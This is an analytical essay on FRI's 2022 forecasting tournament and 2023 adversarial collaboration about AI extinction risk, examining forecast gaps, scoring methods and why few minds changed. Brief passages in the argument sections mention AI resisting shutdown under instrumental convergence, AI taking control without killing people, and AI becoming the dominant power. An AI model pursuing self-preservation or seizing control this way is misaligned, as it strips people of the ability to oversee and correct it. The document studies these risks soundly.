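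3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts worked together and could revise again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts, and its members could make further changes.

At every stage participants gave reasons as well as numbers, writing more than five million words in total. Everyone had to answer the main questions about catastrophe and extinction. Each person also received a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions, on subjects such as AI progress and the future of democracy, and could answer more if they wished.

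Superforecasters and experts had already spent weeks among people like themselves before the two groups met in the third stage. One participant later wondered whether strong team identities had made people more stubborn. All 169 participants followed the same sequence, so there was no control group to separate the effect of argument from the effect of extra time to think.

### What the organisers paid for

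According to the sign-up form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, participants would compete on the accuracy of their forecasts and the persuasiveness of their reasons. Prizes for reasons were meant to go to people whose explanations made others' forecasts more accurate, not just different.

The organisers could use an ordinary scoring rule for questions that resolve by 2030. For later dates, they used reciprocal scoring because good short-run stand-ins for the outcomes are hard to find, as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted the forecasts of the other superforecasters and experts. Those who came closest in these predictions got the best scores.

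The idea is that skilled forecasters who study the same evidence should reach similar answers, so predicting those answers requires studying the evidence too. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had tested this on questions with checkable answers. Forecasters randomly assigned to predict each other's answers were as accurate as those scored against the real outcome, and both groups were more accurate than people with neither incentive. That supports the method for questions that resolve soon, but nobody has been able to test it on forecasts for 2100.

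A simplified example shows how the scoring works. Suppose the penalty for the question on AI extinction by 2100 is

penalty = (s − 0.38)² + (e − 3)²,

where s is someone's prediction of the superforecasters' median and e is their prediction of the AI experts' median, both in percent. The numbers 0.38 and 3 are the medians that the two groups actually gave.

| | Own estimate | Prediction for superforecasters | Prediction for AI experts | Penalty |
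|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 10% | 2% | 5% | 6.6 |
| Forecaster B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 4% | 1.0 |

Forecaster B wins by having a better idea of what other people think. The penalty doesn't depend on either forecaster's own estimate, so reporting 10% doesn't increase A's penalty. Thinking harder about whether 10% is right reduces the penalty only so far as it helps A predict what the others think.

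### How far apart the two groups finished

The tournament counted an AI catastrophe as AI causing the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. For extinction, AI had to reduce the world's population to below 5,000. Hadshar reports these final medians:

| Question | Group | Answers | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
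| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of catastrophe by 2100 is between five and six times the superforecasters', compared with eight times for extinction. The ratios are much larger for earlier dates, reaching 200 for extinction by 2030, although both groups thought extinction by then very unlikely.

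The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the two groups as furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. That is correct in percentage points, but as a ratio, their estimates of extinction from AI did not differ much more than their estimates of extinction from nuclear war. Nuclear experts gave a 0.5% chance that nuclear war would cause extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.07%. The gap is less than half a percentage point, compared with 2.6 points for AI, but the experts' figure is about seven times as high.

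Both groups put the chance of extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, such as asteroid impacts, at about 0.004%, so the experts did not give higher numbers for every risk. Karger pointed out to Rodriguez and Harris that this is also the risk the historical record is most useful for estimating.

Biological risks would have been another useful comparison, but the organisers left them out of the main tournament because some funders feared that discussing them would spread dangerous information. Forecasters estimated them only once, in a survey after the tournament. Superforecasters gave a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.01% chance that one would cause extinction, both far below their figures for AI. Since nobody debated these estimates, they can't show whether people are easier to persuade about pandemics than about AI.

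### Who changed their mind?

FRI reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster and later reviewed the results, noted that the AI experts and superforecasters came somewhat closer on AI risk. But the superforecasters had become less worried during the discussions, which moved them further from the experts' original position, so the experts must have lowered their estimates by more. General existential risk specialists showed no clear pattern.

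Surveys before and after the tournament also suggest that superforecasters became less worried about AI relative to other dangers. The surveys asked how people would divide $50 billion among risks if nobody were spending anything on them. Superforecasters gave the largest share to AI before the tournament and to nuclear risk afterwards. Some participants didn't answer the second survey, so a change in who responded may account for part of this shift. When asked where to put an extra $10,000 on top of current spending, both groups still gave AI the most.

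The shift in AI estimates is not clear evidence that the superforecasters had better arguments. The experts were outnumbered on the AI questions, and McCluskey suspected this created mild peer pressure. He also thought superforecasters were more practised at turning general knowledge into probabilities, which may have made their reasoning more persuasive whether or not it was better.

Individual participants sometimes changed their estimates a lot. McCluskey had put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control at 0.01%, until someone pointed out that an alien invasion might count. The organisers confirmed that it did, and he raised his estimate to 2%. One expert recalled convincing quite a few people to raise their estimates of AI risk, partly by mentioning things they hadn't considered and partly by correcting misreadings of the questions, though this made little difference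 overall. In both cases, estimates changed partly because people came to understand what the question meant, which the discussion step of the IDEA protocol is also supposed to help with.

McCluskey's main success was with a teammate who thought it a great mystery how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. He pointed the teammate to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causation, and the teammate began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that the teammate had other doubts that the two of them never discussed. If someone's low estimate of AI risk rests on many beliefs, changing one of them may hardly change the estimate.

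### What they argued about

According to Hadshar, the teams mainly argued about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it could plausibly kill so many people. Participants with low estimates emphasised how difficult extinction would be. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand belong to peoples with no outside contact, while extinction required fewer than 5,000 survivors anywhere. An AI might have no reason to hunt down people who posed no threat to it.

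Participants with higher estimates replied that a very capable AI could invent technologies nobody has thought of, and that it might kill people without wanting them dead. One team imagined an AI that reduced the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, without regard for the effect on living things.

The argument about remote populations is much stronger against extinction than against the death of 10% of humanity. If it had been the main source of disagreement, the two groups' estimates for catastrophe should have been close. These estimates were somewhat closer in relative terms than those for extinction, but the experts' median was still more than five times the superforecasters', so the groups must also have disagreed about whether AI would cause a disaster at all.

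Teams also disagreed about whether people would hand over control of important systems to AI. Some expected governments and companies to see the danger and, for example, keep AI away from nuclear weapons. Others expected competition and convenience to lead people to give up control, with armed forces using AI to respond faster to a suspected attack. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the groups often had surprisingly similar expectations of technical progress, and differed more about regulation and how dangerous the progress would be.

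A survey after the tournament supports this. It asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070, and described AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or transform the economy as profoundly. This assumption raised the median probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% among superforecasters who answered the survey, and from 2% to 6% among AI experts. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so agreeing on when AGI arrives would have removed only a modest part of the disagreement.

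### Timelines

The main timeline question was when a single AI system would be able to do four things: pass a two-hour test in which judges try to tell it from a human, answer questions well across many subjects, solve programming problems like those used in job interviews, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports a median date of 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for AI experts.

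Both groups also forecast when Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligent machines, would say that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that he would do so by 2050, and AI experts gave 46%. By 2100 the figures were 74.8% and 87%, so both groups thought AGI would probably arrive this century, though they disagreed about timing.

Hadshar also reports how the spread of answers within each group changed over the tournament:

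| Question | Superforecasters' standard deviation | AI experts' standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Date of advanced AI | Fell by 38% | Rose by 35% |
| Bostrom says AGI exists | Fell by 42% | Rose by 207% |

On both questions, the superforecasters' answers converged while the AI experts' answers moved further apart. If the experts had been giving in to social pressure, their answers would probably have converged too. But only nine AI experts answered the first question and five answered the second, and in groups this small one person can completely change the result. For example, if five experts give probabilities of 85%, 86%, 87%, 88% and 89%, and only the one at 85% changes, dropping to 77%, the standard deviation rises from 1.4 to 4.3 percentage points, an increase of about 205%.

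Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the shorter-run questions had too few initial forecasts to measure convergence properly, and called this a flaw in the project. Participants often answered these questions late or only once.

A question about economic growth shows how unreliable the small groups could be. Participants estimated the chance that world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100. FRI asked the question again in the survey after the tournament, when people answered alone and without a prize for accuracy.

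| | Tournament median | Later survey median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34 people) | 3% (78 people) |
| AI experts | 25% (5 people) | 5% (23 people) |

Karger described this question to Rodriguez and Harris as one of the strongest disagreements outside the questions about risk, and the tournament medians differ by a factor of nine. In the later survey the gap almost disappeared. The five experts who answered the question in the tournament were probably unusual, though the experts may have changed their minds. Either way, the tournament is weak evidence that AI experts in general expected explosive growth.

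Of all the AI questions, forecasts moved most clearly on the cost of the largest AI experiment in 2030. McCluskey reported that the AI experts' median fell from $10 billion to $180 million during the tournament, close to the superforecasters' figure. Very few AI experts seem to have answered this kind of question, and only two answered a related one about the computing power used in the largest experiment.

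Four months of practice also didn't make people's answers consistent. In the later survey, superforecasters gave a median chance of 3.8% to growth above 15% by 2070, but only 3% to the same growth by 2100. Growth that occurs by 2070 has also occurred by 2100, so some people must have given the earlier deadline a higher probability than the later one. Similarly, 61% of experts agreed that AGI would arrive within 50 years, while only 36% gave it at least a 50% chance by 2070, even though the two deadlines are only about two years apart. Much of the difference probably arises because experts were asked whether they agreed with the first statement but had to give a probability for the second.

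### Did the scoring reward people for staying close to their own group?

McCluskey worried that intersubjective scoring would encourage groupthink and discourage people from relying on evidence that was hard to explain. By his account, which differs from Hadshar's, the organisers compared each person's own forecast with the median forecast of people outside that person's team. Someone who believed the risk was 10% but expected the median to be 3% would then do best to report 3%. Under the rule Hadshar describes, the same person can report 10% and separately predict that others will say 3%. This removes the direct reward for conformity, but participants who understood the rule as McCluskey did may still have moved their own forecasts towards the median.

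There is a different way in which the scoring could favour one group. Participants with better intersubjective scores tended to give lower estimates of risk, as the top fifth of scorers in each group show:

| Chance by 2100 | All superforecasters | Top-scoring superforecasters (16) | All AI experts | Top-scoring AI experts (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

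These figures are a reason to trust the lower estimates if people who are good at predicting other forecasters are also good at predicting the world. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They predicted experts no better than the experts did. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years, so their advantage may have come from knowing each other.

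The pattern could also appear without any difference in skill. Suppose two people each assume that everyone else shares their estimate of extinction risk, which is 0.1% for the first and 10% for the second. With the simplified penalty from earlier, the first scores about 8 and the second about 142, because 10% is much further from both medians in percentage points. If the penalty were based on ratios instead of percentage-point differences, the two would do about equally badly. So the apparent link between good scores and low estimates could depend heavily on how the organisers measured errors.

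There is some evidence that worried participants did make this mistake. In the journal version, Karger and colleagues found that people who argued strongly for AI risk overestimated how high others' long-range estimates would be. These participants also gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. The researchers suggest that people may have felt freer to look for evidence confirming their views when they were unlikely to get embarrassing feedback. This is plausible, but someone who sincerely believes that the danger will come later would also give extreme forecasts for the distant future.

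The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so accuracy on near-term questions doesn't settle which group deserves more trust.

### Thin and declining engagement

Several participants thought the discussions were too poor to be a fair test of persuasion. Damien Laird wrote that he had often changed his mind in conversation, but perhaps never in a comment thread where people reply at different times. Throughout the tournament he wanted to set up a chat server and calls so that people could find the source of their disagreements.

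Others said their enthusiasm faded. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, said that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten the details of the question. Another estimated that only about a third of the people in one group took part in the discussion. Some answers were clearly careless. One forecaster gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, and another predicted that fewer than 100 more people would ever be born.

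Careless answers like these probably didn't affect the main results much, because a few absurd numbers hardly change a median of 88 forecasts. Dropouts are a more serious problem. According to a reader's summary of the full report, 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts left before the end. If those rates apply to the 89 superforecasters and 80 experts who took part, about 72 superforecasters and 39 experts remained, or almost two superforecasters for every expert.

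The final medians cover 88 of the 89 superforecasters, so they seem to include the last forecasts of people who left early. Some of these people may have left before hearing much from the other side, in which case the medians would understate how much people who stayed for the whole discussion changed their forecasts.

The best evidence against the objection is FRI's finding that few minds changed even among the most active participants. If lack of effort had been the main obstacle, they should have moved noticeably more than the others. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people who write many comments may also hold the firmest opinions. The most active participants also used the same comment threads as everyone else, so the finding doesn't test Laird's suggestion that live conversation would have worked better.

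### Too few machine learning experts

McCluskey did not notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with, and he thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he met. He saw only a small part of the tournament, so other teams may have included machine learning experts. The organisers chose experts by their publications and work history, and someone could qualify through research on AI risk without having built AI systems.

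With about 30 AI experts spread across the teams, many superforecasters would have had only one or two to talk to, and those experts might have known little about how current systems work. It would then be unsurprising if the superforecasters weren't convinced. McCluskey found that many of them saw recent progress as the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. In 2022 he had little evidence to persuade them otherwise, and ChatGPT came out a month after the final forecasts.

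Including more machine learning researchers might not have changed the expert median much. The 3% from the tournament's AI experts is close to the 5% median in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, although the survey question was somewhat different. More such researchers might have changed the quality of the arguments, but the tournament offers no useful comparison on that point.

### Too little time for unfamiliar arguments

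Someone who has never thought about AI risk may need more than a few exchanges to understand the case for it. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, and said that reading up on a new field took a lot of time. The organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey thought the discussions spread people too thinly across the questions, and would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements, such as when AI would become dangerous if it didn't share human goals, and how suddenly it might go from human ability to far greater ability.

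Yet McCluskey also wrote that discussion had mostly stopped being productive after a couple of weeks, although the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. When he read other teams' summaries near the end, he rarely found anything important that his own team had missed. More weeks of the same discussion would therefore probably have achieved little, but spending more time on a few questions might still have helped, because participants could have followed one argument through several replies before moving on.

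The writer Scott Alexander reported that FRI went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, to ask whether they wanted to change their tournament estimates, and that they mostly didn't. This follow-up involved only a few people and no further debate, so it didn't test whether longer discussion would have persuaded them. That was one of the questions behind the adversarial collaboration FRI ran that year.

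## Did eight weeks of moderated argument close the gap?

In April and May 2023 FRI tried again with fewer people, more support and one central question. It recruited 11 people who thought AI very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who thought it a serious possibility. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls them the skeptic group and the concerned group. Over eight weeks the skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but the reasons participants gave suggest that news contributed more to this than the other side's arguments did.

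FRI ran the project as an adversarial collaboration, so participants had to state their opponents' views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. They spent much of their time looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates for 2100.

### Who took part

The organisers picked the skeptics from participants in the 2022 tournament who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. They wanted people who had explained their forecasts well and were pleasant to work with. Nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters, and the other two had taken part in the tournament as experts.

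For the concerned group, the organisers looked for people likely to give a figure above 10%. They recruited AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI, including some from the research organisations Rethink Priorities and Epoch. Several had good public records on short-run forecasts, so the two groups were not simply good forecasters and people who knew about AI.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk and global health, paid for the project, and its staff suggested the first names for the concerned group. This addressed Peter McCluskey's complaint that the tournament's experts had not known enough to make the case well. If the skeptics were still unconvinced, it would be harder to blame weak advocates.

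The concerned group came largely from one professional network, and a different funder might have found people who worry about AI for other reasons. Open Philanthropy's staff also recommended reading for the skeptics, and one of the outside experts who took questions came from the foundation. In principle, a panel of its researchers would also decide whether AI had caused a catastrophe. AI would count as the cause only if more than 80% of them believed the catastrophe wouldn't have happened without AI developed after 2022, so a war or pandemic that people started with AI's help could count.

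The question covered human extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", defined as the world's population staying below one million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years, beginning before 2100.

### How the organisers answered their critics

Scott Alexander had doubted that a couple of months' discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was enough for people new to the arguments about AI extinction. FRI therefore focused on AI and asked participants to work three to ten hours a week for hourly pay. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, the most the organisers would pay for, while the median concerned participant worked 31. Some people did extra work unpaid.

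Before the discussions began, the skeptics read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky on why advanced AI could make this century decisive for humanity. Most also attended three one-hour sessions in which they questioned experts from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

Damien Laird had wanted calls instead of the tournament's comment threads. In the new project, each participant had a video call with a member of the other group every two weeks. The two were asked to summarise each other's views, and then they looked for possible cruxes. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls. They also ran an online forum, where they started threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when people became combative.

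The 35 moderated calls had two participants each, so each person averaged about three. Even including a few unmoderated calls, live conversation took up only about a tenth of the median concerned participant's time and about 4% of the median skeptic's. Most of the arguing still happened in writing, so this was a better test of Laird's idea than the one in 2022, but still not a thorough one.

The preparation was also one-sided. The skeptics had assigned reading and expert sessions on the case for AI risk, while the concerned group had no equivalent on the case against it. The project was therefore a better test of whether the best arguments for concern persuade skeptics than of whether skeptics persuade concerned people.

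In one forum exchange, a skeptic with the alias Kim argued that AI might help build better AI without causing explosive progress. Books had made it easier to produce more books, and computer chips had helped engineers design better chips, but neither process had run out of control. Kim added that AI companies employed only a few hundred top researchers although the world has millions of very clever people, so a shortage of intelligence was not holding the companies back.

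Xander, from the concerned group, replied that the number of people inventing things had been the main limit on economic growth throughout history, and that AI could remove this limit because companies can build data centres much faster than people can raise and educate children. Xander also thought companies could not simply hire a thousand times more researchers, because they would have to find talented people, persuade them to change careers and train them. Many people in the tournament said they had missed this kind of argument, with replies to specific points.

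### Before and after

| | Median | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics at the start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% | 3% |
| Skeptics at the end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% | 2% |
| Concerned at the start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% | 65% |
| Concerned at the end | 20% | 23.4% | 2.4% | 55% |

The concerned group's final mean comes from the individual estimates in Rosenberg and colleagues' appendix. Their summary table gives 23.8%, but the difference is too small to matter here.

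Whether the groups converged depends partly on the measure. The gap between the medians fell from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, and the concerned group's median went from 250 times the skeptics' median to about 167 times. But the ratio between the means hardly changed, from about 52 to about 50, because the skeptics' mean fell along with the concerned group's. The groups finished very far apart on all of these measures.

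Some individuals were much closer than the two groups overall. The most worried skeptic finished at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group at 2.4%, although the organisers had placed them in opposing groups. Several skeptics also disliked being thought of as unconcerned. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

Groups chosen for extreme views tend to drift towards the middle when asked again, but this is less of a problem here because the organisers collected the starting estimates in the table after choosing the groups. They chose the skeptics by their forecasts from 2022 and the concerned group by recommendation and reputation, so much of the drift had probably happened before the starting estimates. Two skeptics started at 1.5% and 3%, and three members of the concerned group started at 10% or less.

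The groups also estimated the chance that, before 2100, AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period. The median was 32% among the concerned and 1% among the skeptics. Rosenberg and colleagues describe these forecasts as closer than those for existential catastrophe. They are closer as a ratio (32 to 1) but further apart in percentage points (31). As in the tournament, the argument that some people would survive almost anything can explain only part of the disagreement, because this question also covers disasters that leave a third of humanity alive.

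### Why people changed their estimates

Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates, five kept them the same and none raised them. If raising and lowering had been equally likely, all six changes would have been downward only 1 time in 64, so the fall probably wasn't random. The members' explanations are better evidence of what caused it.

| Start | End | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
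| 65% | 55% | More weight on AI taking control without wiping people out |
| 60% | 30% | Much greater awareness of the risk in recent months |
| 25% | 20% | Relevant people had taken the risk more seriously than expected |
| 22.9% | 17.5% | Modern humans' effect on other human species looked less bleak than expected |
| 21% | 18% | The EU and US now seemed likely to regulate AI |
| 4% | 2.4% | None |

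GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, and politicians and the public were starting to react. Three of the six attributed their change to that reaction or to the regulation it might bring. The person who went from 60% to 30% mentioned a shift in public awareness, which had just led to a statement on AI risk from many of the field's leading figures.

The group's estimates fell by a total of 55 percentage points, and those three people account for 38 of them. The mean across all 11 members fell by 5 points, with about 3.5 due to policy and public attention and about 1.5 to everything else.

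The fall in the concerned group's median has an even narrower cause, one participant's move from 25% to 20%. This participant held the median estimate at both the start and the end. Had they stayed at 25%, the median would have stayed there too, even with the other five's changes. They lowered their estimate because they were pleasantly surprised by how seriously others were taking the risk.

The best evidence of persuasion in the concerned group comes from the participant who went from 65% to 55%. This person said the forum discussions and forecasting exercises had made them think more about futures in which AI takes over but people survive, at least for a long time. The project's definition of existential catastrophe excludes such futures. The participant gave them a 10% chance, which matches the 10-point drop in the main estimate, so this person may have been just as worried about losing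 control to AI as before.

It isn't always clear whether news or argument changed an estimate. The participant who went from 21% to 18% had left regulation out of the original estimate and had since thought harder about how society would respond. Skeptics had argued throughout that people would respond to danger by adding safeguards, which may have helped prompt that thought, though the participant didn't mention their arguments.

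The project had no control group of concerned researchers who gave estimates in April and again at the end of May without any discussion. The effect of the discussion therefore has to be judged from the participants' own explanations, and people don't always know why they changed their minds.

Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one stayed put and one corrected a typing error. Four of them described new considerations about AI:

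- One went from 0.4% to 1.1% after thinking about a dangerous period in which AI systems have growing power over people but aren't yet clearly superior to them. This skeptic had also come to think it more likely that an AI would feel no connection to humans at all.
- One went from 0.1% to 0.12%, partly because AI might become so useful that people deploy it in risky settings and can't do without it.
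- One went up after discussing instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and protection from being switched off. The same person later decided that regulation might slow progress by restricting open-source work, and finished lower than before, at 2% instead of 3%.
- One went from 0.1% to 0.2% after learning how worried some AI developers were, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI.

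These are the clearest signs that the case for concern had some effect, but the effect was small. Three people's estimates rose by a combined 0.82 percentage points, and the fourth person's fell by one percentage point.

Other skeptics changed their estimates for reasons that had little to do with new arguments. One went from 1.5% to 1% to match calculations for another question. Another halved an estimate of 0.2% after working through the risk step by step and getting a figure about a hundred times lower. The skeptic who had heard about developers' worries had also reread the definition and realised that a disaster before 2100 could count even if the last people died much later. After rereading it again, this skeptic noticed that output below $1 trillion implied the death of at least 85% of the population, and lowered the estimate again.

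Only one skeptic said they had raised an estimate because most people had given higher ones. They doubled it to 0.02%, which was still only a fifth of their initial estimate.

The most interesting explanation came from a skeptic who had started at 0.000001%. On a call, this person guessed that there was about a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change the estimate, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. But a consistent forecaster's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Suppose there is a 50% chance of going up tenfold and a 50% chance of staying the same:

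0.5 × 0.00001% + 0.5 × 0.000001% = 0.0000055%.

That average is more than five times the original figure, so the original was too low. The skeptic noticed the problem and raised the estimate, then revised it again to a final 0.0001%, admitting that the last step involved "frankly very little in the way of logic".

Individual skeptics changed their estimates by factors of two, five or more after rereading a definition or doing a calculation differently, so an estimate of 0.1% is not meaningfully different from one of 0.2%. But these changes were small compared with a gap of more than a hundredfold, and most of the skeptics still gave very low estimates after 80 hours of work. This group did not become much more worried after studying the subject properly, although the tournament's critics had some reason to expect that superforecasters would.

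People in adversarial collaborations commonly change their minds only a little. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs. About 34% reported some updating, 24% reported none, and roughly 41% said it was complicated. Excluding the typing error, 15 of FRI's 22 participants changed their number, but exact figures reveal changes that people might not otherwise mention, such as a move from 0.05% to 0.07%. Some of the surveyed scholars had also run studies with their opponents, whereas FRI's participants had no experiment that could prove either side wrong within eight weeks.

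### Could each side state the other's case?

If the groups had misunderstood each other, we could learn little from the lack of persuasion about the strength of their views. The organisers checked for misunderstanding in the calls, where people summarised their opponents' positions, and again in a final survey that asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. FRI's researchers then compared each group's account of its own case with its opponents' account of it.

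The lists overlapped a great deal. Skeptics said that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical, and that people can probably keep AI under control. The concerned group named all four when summarising the skeptics. Skeptics, in turn, correctly reported that the concerned group worried about rapid progress, the difficulty of giving AI the right goals, and commercial pressure on companies to be careless. One skeptic, adopting the concerned group's voice, complained of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

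Both groups' summaries had gaps, though. The skeptics' own list had two further themes that the concerned group's summary did not list separately, although a few of its members touched on them: that there is too little evidence that AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people, and that 2100 is too soon for AI to become that dangerous. These are close to what Rosenberg and colleagues identify as two main sources of the long-run disagreement, namely what goals AI systems will have and how quickly they will become far more capable than people. The skeptics left out the concerned group's argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

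Listing an opponent's arguments is a fairly weak test of understanding, because someone can remember that the other side worries about instrumental convergence without seeing why anyone finds the argument convincing. FRI's own staff also judged how well the lists matched, and they knew which group had written each one. For a harder test, the organisers could have removed the names and asked the skeptics to pick out which summaries of their case were written by skeptics. They could also have asked participants to predict how a particular opponent would answer a new question, which requires understanding how that person's beliefs fit together.

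There was also no test at the beginning. The skeptics had already spent months in the tournament, so they may have been able to produce much the same lists before the project started. The survey is evidence that the groups knew each other's main arguments by the end, but it can't show that they learned anything during the eight weeks.

The organisers asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group, but not whether they felt understood. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied and one was dissatisfied, while in the concerned group six were satisfied and three were dissatisfied. Some people added that their opponents had misunderstood their arguments or got the facts wrong.

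Rosenberg and colleagues argue against misunderstanding and poor engagement as explanations for the disagreement. They call their evidence "moderate" in the summary and "strong" in the conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because the project makes it unlikely that either side was unaware of the other's case but doesn't show whether a deeper understanding, which might take longer than eight weeks, would have changed more minds.

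### Agreement about the longer run

One participant suggested a survey on a wider range of outcomes, and it showed much more agreement than the main question had. The median probability of powerful AI by 2100 was 90% among skeptics and 88% in the concerned group. "Powerful" meant better than people at thinking tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, as judged by a panel of economists. The skeptics' low estimates of catastrophic risk did not come from doubting that such AI was possible.

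The survey also asked about six bad outcomes. Three were human extinction caused intentionally by people using AI, intentionally by AI, or accidentally by AI. In the fourth, AI would cut the human population to less than half its 2023 level. In the last two, people in the typical country would rate their well-being below 4 out of 10 on average, either because people misused AI or because AI did harm that nobody intended. The median country in the 2023 *World Happiness Report* scored about 5.7.

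| When one of the six happens | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Subtracting the last row from 100% gives a 40% chance of at least one bad outcome within 1,000 years for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. Adding up the skeptics' first three rows gives nearly 40% instead, because medians of separate questions don't have to add up to 100%. Either way, the groups' estimates were much closer for the next 1,000 years than for the rest of this century.

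The organisers asked these questions only once, so nobody knows what participants would have said at the start or whether the project brought them closer. The groups may have agreed about the next 1,000 years all along.

The two groups also expected different kinds of harm. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 was 12%, compared with 0.02% for the skeptics. The skeptics thought it more likely than the concerned group did, with medians of 4% and 2%, that people would use AI to make life miserable without causing extinction, for example through constant surveillance. As a rough guide, if we add up each group's medians for the six outcomes by 2100, extinction makes up about two-thirds of the concerned group's total and less than 1% of the skeptics'.

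The concerned group was more optimistic than the skeptics about the chance of a very good outcome. Its median chance of powerful AI coming into use by 2100 with average well-being above 8 out of 10 was 38%, while the skeptics' was 13.5%. The skeptics put more weight on a middling future, with well-being between 4 and 8 (25.5% against 10%), and on people developing powerful AI without deploying it widely (20.4% against 4%). This difference isn't visible in an estimate of catastrophe alone. The concerned group expected AI to transform the world for better or worse within decades, while the skeptics thought ordinary life would probably continue for longer.

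The two groups disagreed even more about when AI would replace humans as the main force in events, defined as AI having at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median date was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics, three of whom answered "never".

The organisers studied the skeptics' written explanations and held follow-up calls with three of them to find out why those who expected powerful AI by 2100 thought it would take another 350 years to become dominant. Skeptics thought a small share of important tasks might keep needing people for a long time, as had happened with self-driving cars. They also expected AI's physical skills to lag behind its thinking, which matters because an AI would need to control physical resources to become dominant. Two skeptics said AI could learn only so much from text, and that they would expect faster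 progress if it could learn from sensory experience as humans do.

The wording may account for some of the gap. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project asked whether AI would have displaced humans if people followed the advice of AI systems that truly served their interests, or if people gradually enhanced themselves until they became artificial. Some skeptics expected humans and AI to merge slowly in a way that fits none of the project's definitions. Two people who imagine this future could give dates centuries apart, or answer "never", depending on whether they think the result still counts as human.

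## What would each side have to see to change its mind?

The two groups' estimates changed very little over eight weeks of argument in the 2023 collaboration. Participants also forecast how the answers to their cruxes would change their estimates. By these forecasts, even the best crux the groups shared would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical member of the concerned group.

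### From 250 ideas to 37 forecasts

Participants and FRI staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks the staff picked about 11 of the most promising, turned them into yes-or-no questions with deadlines, and asked everyone to spend about ten minutes on each. Three rounds of this produced 33 short forecasts.

The staff then developed the best ideas into four longer questions, and participants spent about an hour on each. Three had 2030 deadlines: whether an evaluator would find that AI had certain dangerous abilities, whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size, and whether the US government would adopt at least five of twelve policies that Luke Muehlhauser had published through Open Philanthropy. The fourth was whether world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in any year up to 2070.

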